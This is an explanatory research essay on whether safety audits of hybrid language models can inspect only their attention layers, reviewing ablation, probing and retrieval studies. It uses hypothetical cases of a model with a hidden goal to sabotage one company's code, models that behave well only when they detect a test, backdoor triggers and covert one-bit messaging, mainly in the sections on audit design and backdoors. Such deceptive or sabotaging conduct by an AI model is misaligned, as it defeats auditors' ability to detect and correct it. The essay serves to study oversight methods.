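# Whether safety audits of hybrid language models can focus on their few attention layers

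## What is a hybrid language model, and what would an attention-focused audit inspect?

A hybrid language model combines two kinds of layers that use earlier text differently. A minority are attention layers, which store an entry for every earlier token (a word or a piece of a word) and weight those entries by relevance. The rest are recurrent layers, which summarise the earlier tokens in a fixed-size array of numbers. An ordinary transformer, the design behind most large language models, has attention in every layer. Developers build hybrids mostly to save memory and computing time on long inputs, because the attention layers' store grows with every token while the recurrent array stays the same size.

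The design has moved quickly from research models to very large ones. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 93 layers, 24 of them attention layers. K3's trillion-parameter predecessor still used attention in every layer, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026).

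The change matters for white-box safety audits, which search for dangerous dispositions, such as deception or a hidden goal, by inspecting a model's internal computation as well as its behaviour. Attention layers are comparatively easy to inspect because their attention weights show which earlier tokens they drew on. Retrieval (reporting a specific item that appeared earlier in the context) also depends heavily on them. Auditors might therefore save effort by inspecting only the few attention layers. Such an attention-focused audit of K3 would cover about a quarter of the layers. Whether it would be effective depends on what the recurrent layers in the other three quarters do.

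### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (7,168 of them in K3), and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. The running total is called the residual stream. At each token position, it is the main channel between layers. If layer 10 detects that a sentence is sarcastic, layer 40 can use that information only because layer 10 added some trace of it to the sum. K3 modifies this scheme with Attention Residuals, which let a layer weight the outputs of earlier layers separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

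Most layers have two parts. One part moves information between tokens and is either attention or recurrent. The other is an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms each token's vector separately. MLPs hold most of a large model's weights. SGLang's *Kimi K3* explains that K3's first layer has one ordinary MLP, while each of the remaining 92 has a pool of small ones, called experts. Moonshot's card lists 896 experts per pool, of which the model uses 16 for each token. Multiplying out the dimensions on the card puts roughly 2.7 of the 2.8 trillion parameters in those pools. An audit that looked only at attention would therefore miss nearly all of K3's weights, even if none of its layers were recurrent. The same gap exists, to a lesser degree, in any transformer.

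### Two ways of using earlier text

An attention layer computes three vectors from each token: a key, a value and a query. It stores the key and value in the KV cache, along with those of all earlier tokens. The layer then compares the token's query with every key in the cache, and a function called softmax turns the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to one. The output is the average of the cached values, weighted by these numbers. Each layer has many heads that do this in parallel, each with its own keys, values and queries.

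Suppose an attention head's cache holds two tokens, the first with key (1,0) and value 3, the second with key (0,1) and value 5. A query of (5,0) scores 5 against the first key and 0 against the second. Without the scaling constant, softmax gives weights of 99.3% and 0.7%, and the head returns 3.01. The output blends the two values slightly, but they remain separate in the cache, and anyone inspecting the head can read off how much each contributed.

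A recurrent layer has no such list. The version in Mamba-2, a design that Tri Dao and Albert Gu published in 2024 and that several hybrids use, updates its state at each token t and then reads from it:

mₜ = aₜ mₜ₋₁ + Bₜ xₜ

yₜ = mₜ · Cₜ

Here m is the recurrent state, the fixed-size array that the layer carries from token to token. At each token, the layer computes a number a, which sets how much of the old state it keeps. B acts as the key, x as the value and C as the query, and y is the output.

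If a layer processes the same two tokens with a starting state of zero and a decay of 0.9, its state after the first token is (3,0). At the second token, the layer shrinks the state to (2.7,0) and adds (0,5), which gives (2.7,5). A query of (1,0) then returns 2.7, which is the original 3 after one step of decay. Because there are only two tokens and their keys are perpendicular, an observer who knew the keys and the decay could recover both original values.

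Retrieval from the state stops working when keys overlap, which is unavoidable once there are more tokens than dimensions. If a third token arrives with key (1,0) and value 4, the state becomes (6.43, 4.5), and a query of (1,0) returns 6.43, which matches nothing in the text. An observer with only the final state can't tell whether 6.43 came from a 3 and a 4 or from one larger value. The attention layer would still store both entries separately.

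K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 use a refinement called the delta rule, in which the layer first reads what its state already returns for the new key, then writes only the difference between that output and the new value. In the example, the decayed state already returns 2.43 for the key (1,0), so at full strength the layer adds 1.57. Later queries then get exactly 4, but the earlier 3 is lost. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) gives the equations for both models' versions. Qwen3.5's version, Gated DeltaNet, fades the whole state at a single rate, while K3's, Kimi Delta Attention, gives each key dimension its own rate, so the layer can keep some kinds of content while clearing others.

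In real models the value is a vector, so the state is a matrix, and each head has its own. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*, which draws on the model's configuration file, lists 96 heads of size 128 for each recurrent layer. On those figures, a recurrent layer's state holds 96 × 128 × 128 numbers, about 1.6 million, regardless of context length. An attention layer in K3 caches a compressed entry of roughly 512 numbers per token, or about 540 million numbers at the full context length of 1,048,576 tokens. On very long inputs, the attention layers therefore hold almost all of the stored past, with more than a hundred times as many numbers as the recurrent layers across the whole model.

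On short inputs, K3's recurrent states, summed over all layers, contain more numbers than its KV cache. This holds until the context reaches around 8,000 tokens, and many conversations never get that long. Counting numbers is a crude way to measure memory, since many of them may be redundant, but the count is a reason to be wary of treating the recurrent state as a small addition to the cache.

A full KV cache is also easier to inspect after a session than a recurrent state. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), a post about the software that runs the model, describes a recurrent state that is overwritten in place. At the end of a long session, an auditor can look up the entry for token 200 in the KV cache, but can recover the recurrent state from that point only by using a saved copy or rerunning the session.

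### How few attention layers remain

The proportion of attention varies a good deal between current hybrids.

| Model | Attention layers | Recurrent layers | Recurrent layers per attention layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 24 of 93 | 69 | about 3 |
| Qwen3.5 (Alibaba) | 1 in 4 | 3 in 4 | 3 |
| Nemotron-H, 8B version (NVIDIA) | 4 of 52 | 24 | 6 |
| Granite-4.0-H (IBM) | 4 of 40 | 36 | 9 |

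*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) examined twelve public models from four hybrid families and is the source for the Qwen3.5 pattern of three recurrent layers followed by one attention layer. The Nemotron-H figure of 4 attention layers in 52 isn't directly comparable with K3's, because NVIDIA counts MLPs as separate layers (24 of the 52), while K3's count treats each MLP as part of the layer it belongs to. Counting only the layers that move information between tokens, Nemotron-H has 4 attention layers out of 28, or 14% rather than about 8%.

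Some hybrid models also reuse attention weights across layers. *Massive Activations* counts thirteen layer positions that contain attention among the 81 in the 7-billion-parameter Zamba2, and those thirteen share attention weights. An auditor would have fewer distinct components to study, but the same weights may function differently at different depths.

*A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) partly explains why developers can use so few attention layers. It trained models with 24, 12, 6 and 3 recurrent layers per attention layer, and others with no attention. In models of 340 million parameters, the best ratio for each of six recurrent designs gave average scores in a narrow range, from 0.436 to 0.456, on short multiple-choice tests. For one design, Gated DeltaNet, the best version on those tests had no attention layers. But the models were tiny and the tests easy, so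 the results are weak evidence about long inputs, where retrieval is the main reason for keeping any attention.

The models in the table are sequential hybrids, which interleave attention layers with recurrent layers. Parallel hybrids, such as Falcon-H1 from the Technology Innovation Institute, run attention heads and recurrent heads in parallel within every layer and combine their outputs. A parallel hybrid therefore has no small set of attention layers for an auditor to focus on. The best available substitute is to inspect the attention heads in every layer and ignore the recurrent heads, which saves much less work.

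Designs also change between releases. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model in December 2026, as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3", but part of the architecture also changed. Sebastian Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* finds the same 69 recurrent layers in both models, but Moonshot replaced the attention in the other 24 layers with a sparse form. In K3, each attention layer weights every earlier token. In K3.1 Pro, a learned component called an indexer first selects up to 2,048 token positions for each query, and the layer attends only to those.

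At the full context length, that is one token in 512. A token the indexer leaves out can affect the current token only indirectly, through a recurrent state or through a selected token that already carried its information. So K3.1 Pro's attention weights are a less complete record of where its output came from than K3's are. An auditor would also want to know why the indexer picked the tokens it did, and the attention weights don't record that.

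### What a white-box audit looks for

Behavioural testing can miss problems because a model that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave well only in the test. A white-box auditor therefore looks for internal signs that don't depend on the model's cooperation. These include a representation that a statement is false while the model is asserting it, a goal that shapes the model's choices but never appears in its answers, a dormant response to a trigger phrase, and an internal marker that the current conversation is an evaluation.

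Research in this area often uses three methods. An ablation removes or zeroes a component to see what stops working. A transplant copies an internal activation or state from one run into another to see whether the first run's behaviour appears in the second. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's internal activations.

Probes, ablations and transplants support different conclusions. A successful probe shows that information is present at some point in the model, but the model may never use it. Ablations and transplants test for use. Ablation is less precise, because zeroing a component can damage a model in ways unrelated to the behaviour under study. If zeroing the state (2.7,5) stops a model from answering a question, the answer may have been in the state, or the later layers may malfunction when they receive zeros.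 Copying the state (2.7,5) into a run with a different history, and seeing the answer change to match the copied state, is better evidence.

An auditor can also apply these methods to recurrent layers by zeroing a recurrent state, copying it or training a probe on it. Attention layers also produce attention weights as part of their normal computation, and these record which positions the layer draws information from.

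### Three versions of the proposal

"Focus on the attention layers" could mean at least three things, and they differ a lot in how much they leave unread.

The narrowest kind is a heads-only audit. The auditor examines the attention weights and studies which tokens each attention head draws on, what it copies forward, and what stops working when it is removed. In K3, that means 2,304 heads. The audit leaves out 6,624 recurrent heads and their states, all of the MLPs, and the contents of the residual stream.

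Even in the attention layers that such an audit covers, the weights can mislead. In many transformers, a head with nothing useful to contribute puts much of its weight on the first token, because softmax weights must sum to one. A heavy weight on that token then means very little. K3's attention layers include a gate that lets a head output nothing instead. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* reports that in the original work on this gate, the share of attention going to the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. The gate reduces this effect, but a head can now weight a token heavily while its gate suppresses the result, so an auditor has to read the gate as well.

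A more serious problem for a heads-only audit is that cached keys and values can contain information from earlier tokens. An attention layer computes the key and value for token 300 from the residual stream at that token, after the recurrent layers below have written to it. A head that puts all its weight on token 300 may therefore be retrieving a summary that a recurrent layer built from the previous 299 tokens. An auditor who looks only at the attention weight would then wrongly identify token 300 as the source.

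A broader version, which could be called a readout audit, addresses some of this. The auditor reads activations only at the attention layers, for instance by training probes on the residual stream where it enters each one. The residual stream is cumulative, so these readings include whatever the recurrent layers have added at that token. SemiAnalysis lists K3's attention layers at positions 4, 8 and so on up to 92, plus 93, so at most three recurrent layers separate consecutive readings, and the last reading comes at the top of the stack. The gaps are much longer in Granite-4.0-H. If a model's last attention layer sits below the top, the audit also misses everything computed above it. In a parallel hybrid, a readout audit would take readings at every layer.

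A readout audit never reads the recurrent state itself. In the worked example, the state was (2.7,5), and the query (1,0) retrieved only the 2.7. The 5 stayed in the state, where a later query could retrieve it, but it didn't affect the residual stream at that token. The audit could have detected the 5 earlier, at the token where it entered the state, if the auditor was taking readings then and knew what to look for. Information that builds up gradually over many tokens has no single point of entry to check. Readings at the attention layers also show a sum of layer outputs, so an auditor can't tell from these readings alone which of the layers in between produced a given signal.

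The most cautious version is an attention-first audit, which can inspect any component but starts with the attention layers and moves on to the recurrent layers only if something looks wrong. When the first pass finds nothing, this saves work but risks missing problems in the recurrent layers, since they are never examined.

Suppose that the first pass raises suspicion in 30% of models with a hidden goal that operates through the recurrent state, and that the full inspection then catches 90% of those. The audit finds 27% of such models, and better tools for the second stage could raise that to at most 30%. Suspicion can also come from elsewhere, such as odd behaviour in testing, but behaviour gives the least warning when a model hides its goal well. An attention-first audit therefore depends on how often problems in the recurrent layers leave some mark at the attention layers, which only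 experiments can determine.

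## Why might the attention layers be enough?

It is plausible that dangerous behaviour would often be visible in the attention layers. Suppose a coding model has a hidden goal of weakening any software that belongs to one company. The company's name appears only once, in a file header 30,000 tokens before the function the model is now writing. To act on its goal, the model needs that name while writing the function. If only attention can carry an exact name that far, an attention head must read the header at that point, and an auditor monitoring the heads can see this.

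The argument has four premises:

1. Acting on a hidden plan requires specific facts from the context, such as a name, a date, a trigger phrase or a sign that the conversation is a test.
2. In a hybrid, exact retrieval of such facts runs through the attention layers.
3. Attention is addressable, so an auditor can read off, token by token, where each head drew its information from.
4. A few heads do most of this work, which gives the auditor a short list to study.

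The evidence for these premises is uneven. The first has almost no evidence from hybrids. Researchers have tested the second directly in several hybrids, and it holds up well for most retrieval over long distances. The third is true of attention by design, with exceptions that matter in practice. The fourth has good support in small models, although the short list changes with the task.

### What happens when a hybrid loses its attention

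Michalak and Abreu (2025) state the second premise most strongly. In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, they concluded that only the attention layers in hybrids perform retrieval. They tested three models. Google's RecurrentGemma-2B and RecurrentGemma-9B have one attention layer for every two recurrent layers, and during generation their attention covers only the latest 2,048 tokens. Jamba-Mini-1.6, from AI21 Labs, has 51 billion parameters. Four of its 32 layers are attention layers, and they can draw on the whole context.

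The experiment removed attention heads gradually, keeping the most sharply focused ones for longest. The measure of focus was the entropy of each head's attention weights:

H = −Σ aₜ log₂ aₜ

Here aₜ is the weight on token t. A head that spreads its weight evenly over four tokens has an entropy of 2 bits, while one that puts 97% on one token and 1% on each of the others has about 0.24 bits. Michalak and Abreu kept the k lowest-entropy heads in each attention layer and set the output of the rest to zero, so k = 0 removes all attention. In the main runs, they did this only while the model generated its answer, after it had processed the prompt with every attention head active.

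The task was a needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a model has to find one sentence in a long irrelevant text. The needle was a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park, hidden in essays by Paul Graham, and the model had to name the best thing to do in San Francisco. The 100 prompts covered ten lengths, up to 4,096 tokens, and ten needle positions. Answers earned up to five points, with partial credit for key phrases.

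Jamba scored 100% with as few as 27 of its 32 heads per layer. Its score declined slowly as the number of heads fell to 6, then collapsed with fewer. The two RecurrentGemma models could still retrieve with two or three heads per layer, and the smaller one with just one. Without attention, all three models failed, even when Michalak and Abreu gave them the context and question twice, which helps purely recurrent models. Their paper reports 0% for all three. The bachelor's thesis behind it, Michalak's *Exploring Retrieval in Hybrid SSM-Transformers* (2025), gives about 3% for Jamba, which is too little to change the conclusion.

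The result extended an earlier one from the same group. Zani, Michalak and Abreu (2025) had found in *Contextual Sparsity as a Tool for Mechanistic Understanding of Retrieval* that RecurrentGemma-2B lost all retrieval without attention, that 2 of 10 heads were enough to preserve nearly all of it, and that the general quality of the model's text declined only modestly.

These experiments are small. Every prompt used the same needle, and the question repeated several of its words, which made the match about as easy as possible. Zeroing attention also damaged more than retrieval. When Michalak and Abreu removed attention while RecurrentGemma-2B read the prompt as well as while it answered, one of its answers was "I am a programmer", repeated seven times. A model that damaged would fail a needle test even if its retrieval took place outside the attention layers.

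### The 84% figure, and what else attention does

The paper's abstract reports that 15% of the heads were enough for near-perfect retrieval while preserving 84% of performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The 15% refers to Jamba at k = 5, which keeps 20 of its 128 attention heads. The 84% doesn't match the results in the body of the paper, where this version of Jamba scored only six points below the unmodified model on MMLU. Michalak's thesis gives the relative loss as 7.4%, so about 93% of the MMLU score survived. It also reports that the needle score at k = 5 fell by 16.4%, which leaves 84%. The 84% in the abstract therefore seems to be the retrieval figure, mistakenly attributed to MMLU.

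| Jamba-Mini-1.6 | Needle test | MMLU | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 heads per attention layer | down 16.4% | down about 6 points | down 9.1 points |
| No attention | about 0–3% accuracy | down about 42 points | down 6.6 points |

With the correction, "near-perfect" retrieval means losing about a sixth of the score, so an auditor who studied only the 20 remaining heads would miss part of the retrieval mechanism.

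The other columns help show whether attention does anything besides retrieval. GLUE is an older collection of nine language-understanding tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence or whether one sentence follows from another. Jamba's GLUE score dropped little without attention, and was slightly higher with no attention than with five heads per layer. Michalak suspects that the entropy ranking kept some of the wrong heads. This is plausible because idle heads that put their attention weight on the first token also have very low entropy.

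The 42-point loss on MMLU, which left Jamba's score close to random guessing, is harder to interpret. MMLU may depend on retrieval much more than GLUE does, or attention may have other important functions that GLUE is too easy to reveal. Michalak concedes that the second explanation is possible but thinks the GLUE scores count against it. Research on how retrieval heads operate provides better evidence for the first.

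### Gather-and-aggregate heads

*Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) describes retrieval as a two-step process. For example, a prompt might contain a small dictionary with one entry per line, including "scallops:84", followed by a request for the value of "scallops". A gather head first condenses each line into the vector at its final token, the line break. At the end of the prompt, an aggregate head then compares these summaries, puts most of its weight on the line break after "scallops:84", and copies out the 84.

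MMLU questions have the same structure, since the model has to match its answer to one of four lettered lines and then print the letter. In a pruned version of the transformer Llama-3.1-8B, disabling a single gather or aggregate head cut MMLU accuracy from 66% to 25%, the score expected from guessing. Scores on tests of general knowledge that don't require choosing a letter stayed at 39%. So a model can contain the relevant knowledge and still fail MMLU because it can't match its answer to the right letter.

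Bick and colleagues found the same two-step process in purely recurrent models, though it was spread over more and weaker heads. When they disabled aggregation in nine attention heads of the hybrid Zamba2-7B, MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while knowledge scores stayed at about 70%. Failed retrieval is therefore the likelier explanation for most of Jamba's loss too, although nobody ran the matching knowledge tests on Jamba.

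The Zamba2 experiment deliberately left gathering intact by zeroing the heads' attention only at the last token, where aggregation happens. It therefore shows that aggregation depends on attention, but not which layers write the summaries. If recurrent layers write them, an auditor following the attention weights could trace an output back to the line break where a summary is stored, but not to the text it summarizes.

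### Where exclusivity goes too far

Later work supports a weaker version of the second premise, that attention does most of the retrieval. *The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) used transplants instead of ablations to test hybrids on questions that require two lookups, such as finding a ball by first working out who owns it. On the tasks with arbitrary keys and numbers, Nemotron-H's four attention layers accounted for 95% of the step that turns the owner into an answer. But in some hybrids, the recurrent layers above the last attention layer could also look up a fact in their own state. Writing a different fact into that state multiplied the odds of the corresponding answer by 1.3 to 2.7. Michalak and Abreu's strict claim is therefore false for hybrids in general, though it may be true of the three models they tested.

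Whether a model needs attention also depends on how far back the information is. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) concludes that attention is necessary for recalling information from more than a few hundred tokens back, while recurrent layers work well with very short contexts. Recalling the name in the file header, 30,000 tokens back, therefore requires attention, but recalling a password from the user's latest message may not.

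The division also depends on training, not only on architecture. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) reports that combining two training changes aimed at recall made four linear-attention designs slightly better than conventionally trained softmax attention at recall over 512 tokens or more. Softmax attention with the same training was still better. An auditor who relies on the second premise should therefore test it on the model being audited.

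### How short is the list of heads?

The idea that a few attention heads handle retrieval predates most hybrid models. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) found that only about 3% to 6% of the heads in a range of transformers regularly copied the requested tokens from the context.

Bick, Xing and Gu (2026), in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, turned this into a method for building hybrids. They ranked the 512 attention heads of Llama-3.2-1B by how much the score on a dictionary-lookup test fell when each was removed. They kept the top ten, replaced the other 502 with recurrent heads, and trained the result to imitate the original. The new model scored 99% on dictionary lookup, compared with 13.2% for a version with no attention heads, and recovered 95% of the original's average on a wider set of retrieval-heavy tests. This is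 the best support for the fourth premise, since the same ten heads served for every test. However, the training taught the model to work with those ten heads, so retrieval may be less concentrated in a few heads in hybrids that weren't designed this way.

Larger hybrids provide similar evidence. *Probing Hybrid Language Models for In-Context Recall* traces recall in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-Hybrid to a small set of attention heads. Kale and colleagues found that eight heads accounted for most of the effect in one step of their two-step questions.

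The right heads are hard to find. Michalak and Abreu's method picks them while the model runs, following an approach to sparsity from *Deja Vu* (2023). *Deja Vu* found that large transformers could skip up to 80% of their attention heads on a given input, but which heads they could skip depended on the input. Five heads per layer may be enough for any one prompt, while thousands of prompts together may need many more.

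A list of the attention heads that matter for one task can transfer badly to another. Bick and colleagues ranked the heads in Zamba2-7B by their importance for dictionary lookup. Disabling the top ten lowered the model's MMLU score only from 65.1% to 63.0%, and disabling about 50 lowered it to 37.7%. But disabling just nine heads picked specifically for MMLU lowered it to 34.9%. The two experiments disabled heads in slightly different ways, but the gap is large, even though both tasks are fairly simple retrieval. An auditor would have to list the heads for a task such as retrieving evidence that a conversation is a test, without knowing which prompts would reveal them.

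Some heads are also hard to find with the usual methods. *Probing Hybrid Language Models for In-Context Recall* found part of the recall circuit only by looking at what each head's output contributed to the answer.

### Reading the weights

When attention does retrieve a fact, its weights can be very informative to an auditor. Michalak and Abreu found that when RecurrentGemma-2B began generating its answer, the weights had a tall peak on exactly the needle token that the model had to produce next. Their interventions confirm that the peak affects the answer. The unmodified model scored 50.3% on the needle test. The score dropped to 3.7% when they zeroed the model's attention to the needle during generation, and rose to 85.7% when they left attention only on the needle.

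The 3.7% that remained complicates this argument, though. Those successes came from prompts where the needle was already outside the 2,048-token window, so attention couldn't reach it during generation anyway. The model had processed the needle while reading the prompt, and some trace of it survived elsewhere. Michalak suggests the trace could be in the first word of the answer, which the model produces as it finishes the prompt, or in cached entries for other tokens. The experiment doesn't rule out the recurrent state either. In each case, an auditor reading the attention weights during the answer would see no attention to the needle, even though the answer came from it.

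### Does a hidden plan need a specific fact?

The best support for the first premise comes from research on backdoors, which are planted responses to a trigger phrase. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied a harmless backdoor in the transformer Gaperon-8B, where a nine-token Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French. Attention heads in the first 10% to 20% of the layers combined information from the phrase into a signal at the last token. This fits the argument well because the behaviour depends on exact tokens and attention collects them.

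After attention collected the trigger in this model, probes trained to recognise languages classified the activations as English through the middle and later layers, although the model was about to write French. According to *LLM Forensics* (2026), which studied the same family of models, the MLP in the final layer then turned the hidden signal into French output. An audit limited to attention heads would not examine that step.

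Backdoors are also an unusually favourable case, because whoever plants one chooses a fixed phrase as the trigger. A hidden goal that emerged during training might have no such phrase. A model could classify a conversation as a test because it seems artificial overall, with a tidy scenario, an oddly convenient temptation and no typing errors, even though no single token gives that impression. Other dispositions, such as giving slightly worse help with safety research, might need no cue beyond the topic.

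Recurrent layers are probably good at forming general impressions. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li, 2026) compared the transformer Olmo 3 with a matched hybrid on the same text. The hybrid was better at predicting most kinds of words, especially words that carry content, and at tracking people and things. The transformer was better at closing brackets. Li suggests that recurrent layers help by tracking what a document is about, while attention helps with copying and matching. This explanation is an interpretation, because the comparison didn't intervene on either kind of layer, but it suggests that the first premise fails for the kind of cue recurrent layers handle best.

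### Has anyone tried such an audit?

As of December 2026, no lab or researcher appears to have proposed or run a safety audit restricted to a hybrid's attention layers. The closest existing work is a backdoor scanner from Microsoft. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that triggers produce distinctive patterns in a poisoned model's attention heads, and Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists a "double triangle" in the attention weights as the first of three warning signs. Besides attention patterns, the scanner checks the model's output probabilities and tries to make the model leak the poisoned examples it has memorised. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) also found that triggers produce unusually consistent patterns in certain heads, but in ordinary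 transformers rather than hybrids.

Hybrids have been audited, but with other methods or for other aims. Liu, in *Auditing a Hidden-Communication Failure Mode in Hybrid Attention*, trained the hybrid Qwen3.6-27B to pass itself a hidden one-bit message, then measured how often it decoded the message correctly. This tests behaviour and doesn't single out any type of layer. *The Mask Is Not the Model* (2026) is about a more basic fault, in which a model's predictions depend on tokens that come later in the text. The usual check inspects the attention mask, which stops attention layers from using later tokens. Two of the eight models in the study had no attention, so there was no mask to inspect. On a hybrid, the check could find no fault while covering only the attention layers.

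### From retrieval to dangerous behaviour

Michalak and Abreu concluded from their results that a strict division between layer types "would enable targeted analysis of specific capabilities by studying the corresponding specialized components". This is reasonable for retrieval. Someone studying how Jamba retrieves information from its context should start with its four attention layers.

The case for focusing a safety audit on attention also assumes that the computation that makes a model dangerous is in attention. This doesn't follow from the claim that retrieval needs attention, even if all four premises are true. In the example of the company name in the file header, an honest model instructed to follow that company's style guide would also have to look up the name before writing the function. The honest model and the saboteur could have identical attention weights at that moment and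 differ in what later layers do with the name, so an auditor who sees only the lookup can't tell them apart.

A readout audit would do better here, since its probes might find a trace of the intention alongside the name. The retrieval experiments give no evidence that they would, because those experiments show which layers retrieve facts, and a probe for intentions has to work whichever layer retrieved them.

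The GLUE result counts against the narrow audit. The more completely attention specialises in retrieval, the more of the other work the recurrent layers and MLPs must do. Jamba could still judge sentiment and follow simple inferences almost as well after all its attention was removed. Deciding whether a user is suspicious, or whether a request looks like a test, is arguably closer to those tasks than to retrieving a specific sentence. Michalak and Abreu removed only attention, so they couldn't measure how much such decisions depend on the recurrent layers.

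## How much does a hybrid depend on its recurrent layers, and can training change that?

In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) removed the recurrent and attention components in turn from two small hybrids. Qwen3.5-0.8B is a sequential hybrid with 18 recurrent layers and 6 attention layers. Falcon-H1-0.5B is a parallel hybrid with an attention branch and a recurrent branch in each of its 36 blocks.

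Their most striking results are for perplexity, which measures a model's uncertainty about the next token. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text and scores on MMLU and HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending for a short passage. Guessing would score about 25% on either test.

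| Model and measure | Intact | No recurrent layers | No attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, perplexity | 7.6 | 268,337 (×35,200) | 625 (×82) |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, MMLU | 48.9% | 25.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, HellaSwag | 51.6% | 26.8% | 34.1% |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B, perplexity | 5.6 | 295 (×53) | 17.7 (×3.2) |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B, MMLU | 56.8% | 22.4% | 22.8% |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B, HellaSwag | 51.2% | 26.5% | 36.9% |

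Both models need both their attention and recurrent layers. Removing either kind reduces MMLU scores to chance and school mathematics scores to zero or nearly zero. But removing the recurrent layers raises perplexity far more than removing attention does. It also brings HellaSwag scores close to chance, while both models still score above chance without attention.

### How much of the 35,000-fold rise is due to recurrence?

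The Qwen figures exaggerate the difference because Borobia and colleagues removed three times as many recurrent layers as attention layers, and skipping a layer in Qwen also skips its MLP. To see how much of the damage came from the number of layers alone, they also removed 18 layers at random. This raised perplexity to about 1.7 million on average, more than removing the 18 recurrent layers did.

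Removing the six attention layers did more damage than removing six random layers typically did, as long as layer 0, the first recurrent layer, stayed in place. The result was 625 for the attention layers and an average of 350 for the four random trials that kept layer 0. The fifth trial happened to remove layer 0 and reached 204,370, which raised the average for all five to 41,154. Layer 0 changes the residual stream by about twice the length of the vector it receives, four times the average for other layers. Much of the 35,000-fold rise may come from losing this layer and 18 MLPs.

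Falcon allows a cleaner comparison. Borobia and colleagues zeroed 36 branches of each kind and left every MLP running, and perplexity still rose 53-fold without recurrence against 3.2-fold without attention. Even this isn't quite even-handed. The recurrent branches hold 34.6% of the model's weights and the attention branches 6.4%, by the count that Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) give in *Where Should LoRA Go?*

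The damage from removing a layer depends as much on its depth as on its kind. Removing the recurrent branches from the first third of Falcon cut MMLU from 56.8% to 25.5%, while removing them from the last third cut it only to 53.8%. Removing the attention branches instead gave 27.8% and 55.3%. In Qwen, removing layer 15, an attention layer in the middle, did the most damage, followed by layer 0. Every later layer builds on the output of the early ones, so damage near the bottom spreads through the whole model, and its size is weak evidence of what the early layers compute.

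Removing recurrent layers can also disable attention indirectly. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* found that a few entries in the residual stream grow very large just before each attention layer. Deleting the four largest entries at the input to each attention layer lowered average accuracy by 22% to 64%, depending on the model. The layers just below attention in these hybrids are recurrent, so removing them probably also removes large entries that attention needs.

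Borobia and colleagues tested two ways to find the layers that matter with less computation. The first, how much removing a layer changed the model's next-token prediction, had almost no correlation with the loss of accuracy (−0.07 in Qwen and −0.005 in Falcon). The second, how much a layer changes the residual stream, did somewhat better (0.55 and 0.27). Neither is reliable enough to justify skipping a layer in an audit.

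They also compared Qwen with Qwen2.5-0.5B, an ordinary transformer of similar size. Removing six random layers raised the transformer's perplexity about 640,000-fold, against 5,400-fold for the hybrid. The ratio between these increases is very uncertain because there were so few trials. They suggest the hybrid was less affected because neighbouring layers of the other kind partly compensate for a missing one. If that's right, removing a layer from a hybrid may understate what the layer does in the intact model.

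### Cutting the memory but keeping the layer

Lee, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Memory Pathways*, intervened more selectively, keeping every layer running and blocking only what it could carry forward from earlier text. They split each input into two segments, such as a document and a question about it, and stopped either attention or the recurrent state from carrying information across the boundary.

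To block attention, they added a mask to the score between the query at token t and the key at token s, before softmax. If σ(t) is the segment that contains token t, the mask is:

M(t,s) = 0 if s ≤ t and σ(s) = σ(t); otherwise −∞

Softmax turns a score of −∞ into a weight of exactly zero, so tokens in the question can attend to each other but not to the document.

To block recurrence, they reset the state at the boundary. In the notation used earlier for Mamba-2, the update becomes:

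mₜ = gₜ aₜ mₜ₋₁ + Bₜ xₜ

Here g is 0 at the first token of a new segment and 1 everywhere else. In the earlier example, the state was (2.7,5) when a third token arrived with key (1,0) and value 4, and the new state was (6.43,4.5). If that third token opens a new segment, the layer discards the old state and holds (4,0). It then processes the question as usual, but its state contains nothing from the document.

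Lee and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-4B on about 8,200 questions with an average context of 84,000 tokens. The model scored 30.2% with both pathways available, 20.2% when only attention could carry information from earlier context, and 5.1% when only the recurrent state could. The two restricted scores add up to 25.3%, so at least 4.9 points of the full score came from questions where neither pathway was enough alone.

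The 20.2% doesn't come from the attention layers alone, because the keys and values they read from the document depended partly on the recurrent layers' output. The test shows which pathway carries information across the boundary, but not which layers produced that information. An auditor would be wrong to take the 20.2% as evidence that two-thirds of the model's performance happens in the attention layers.

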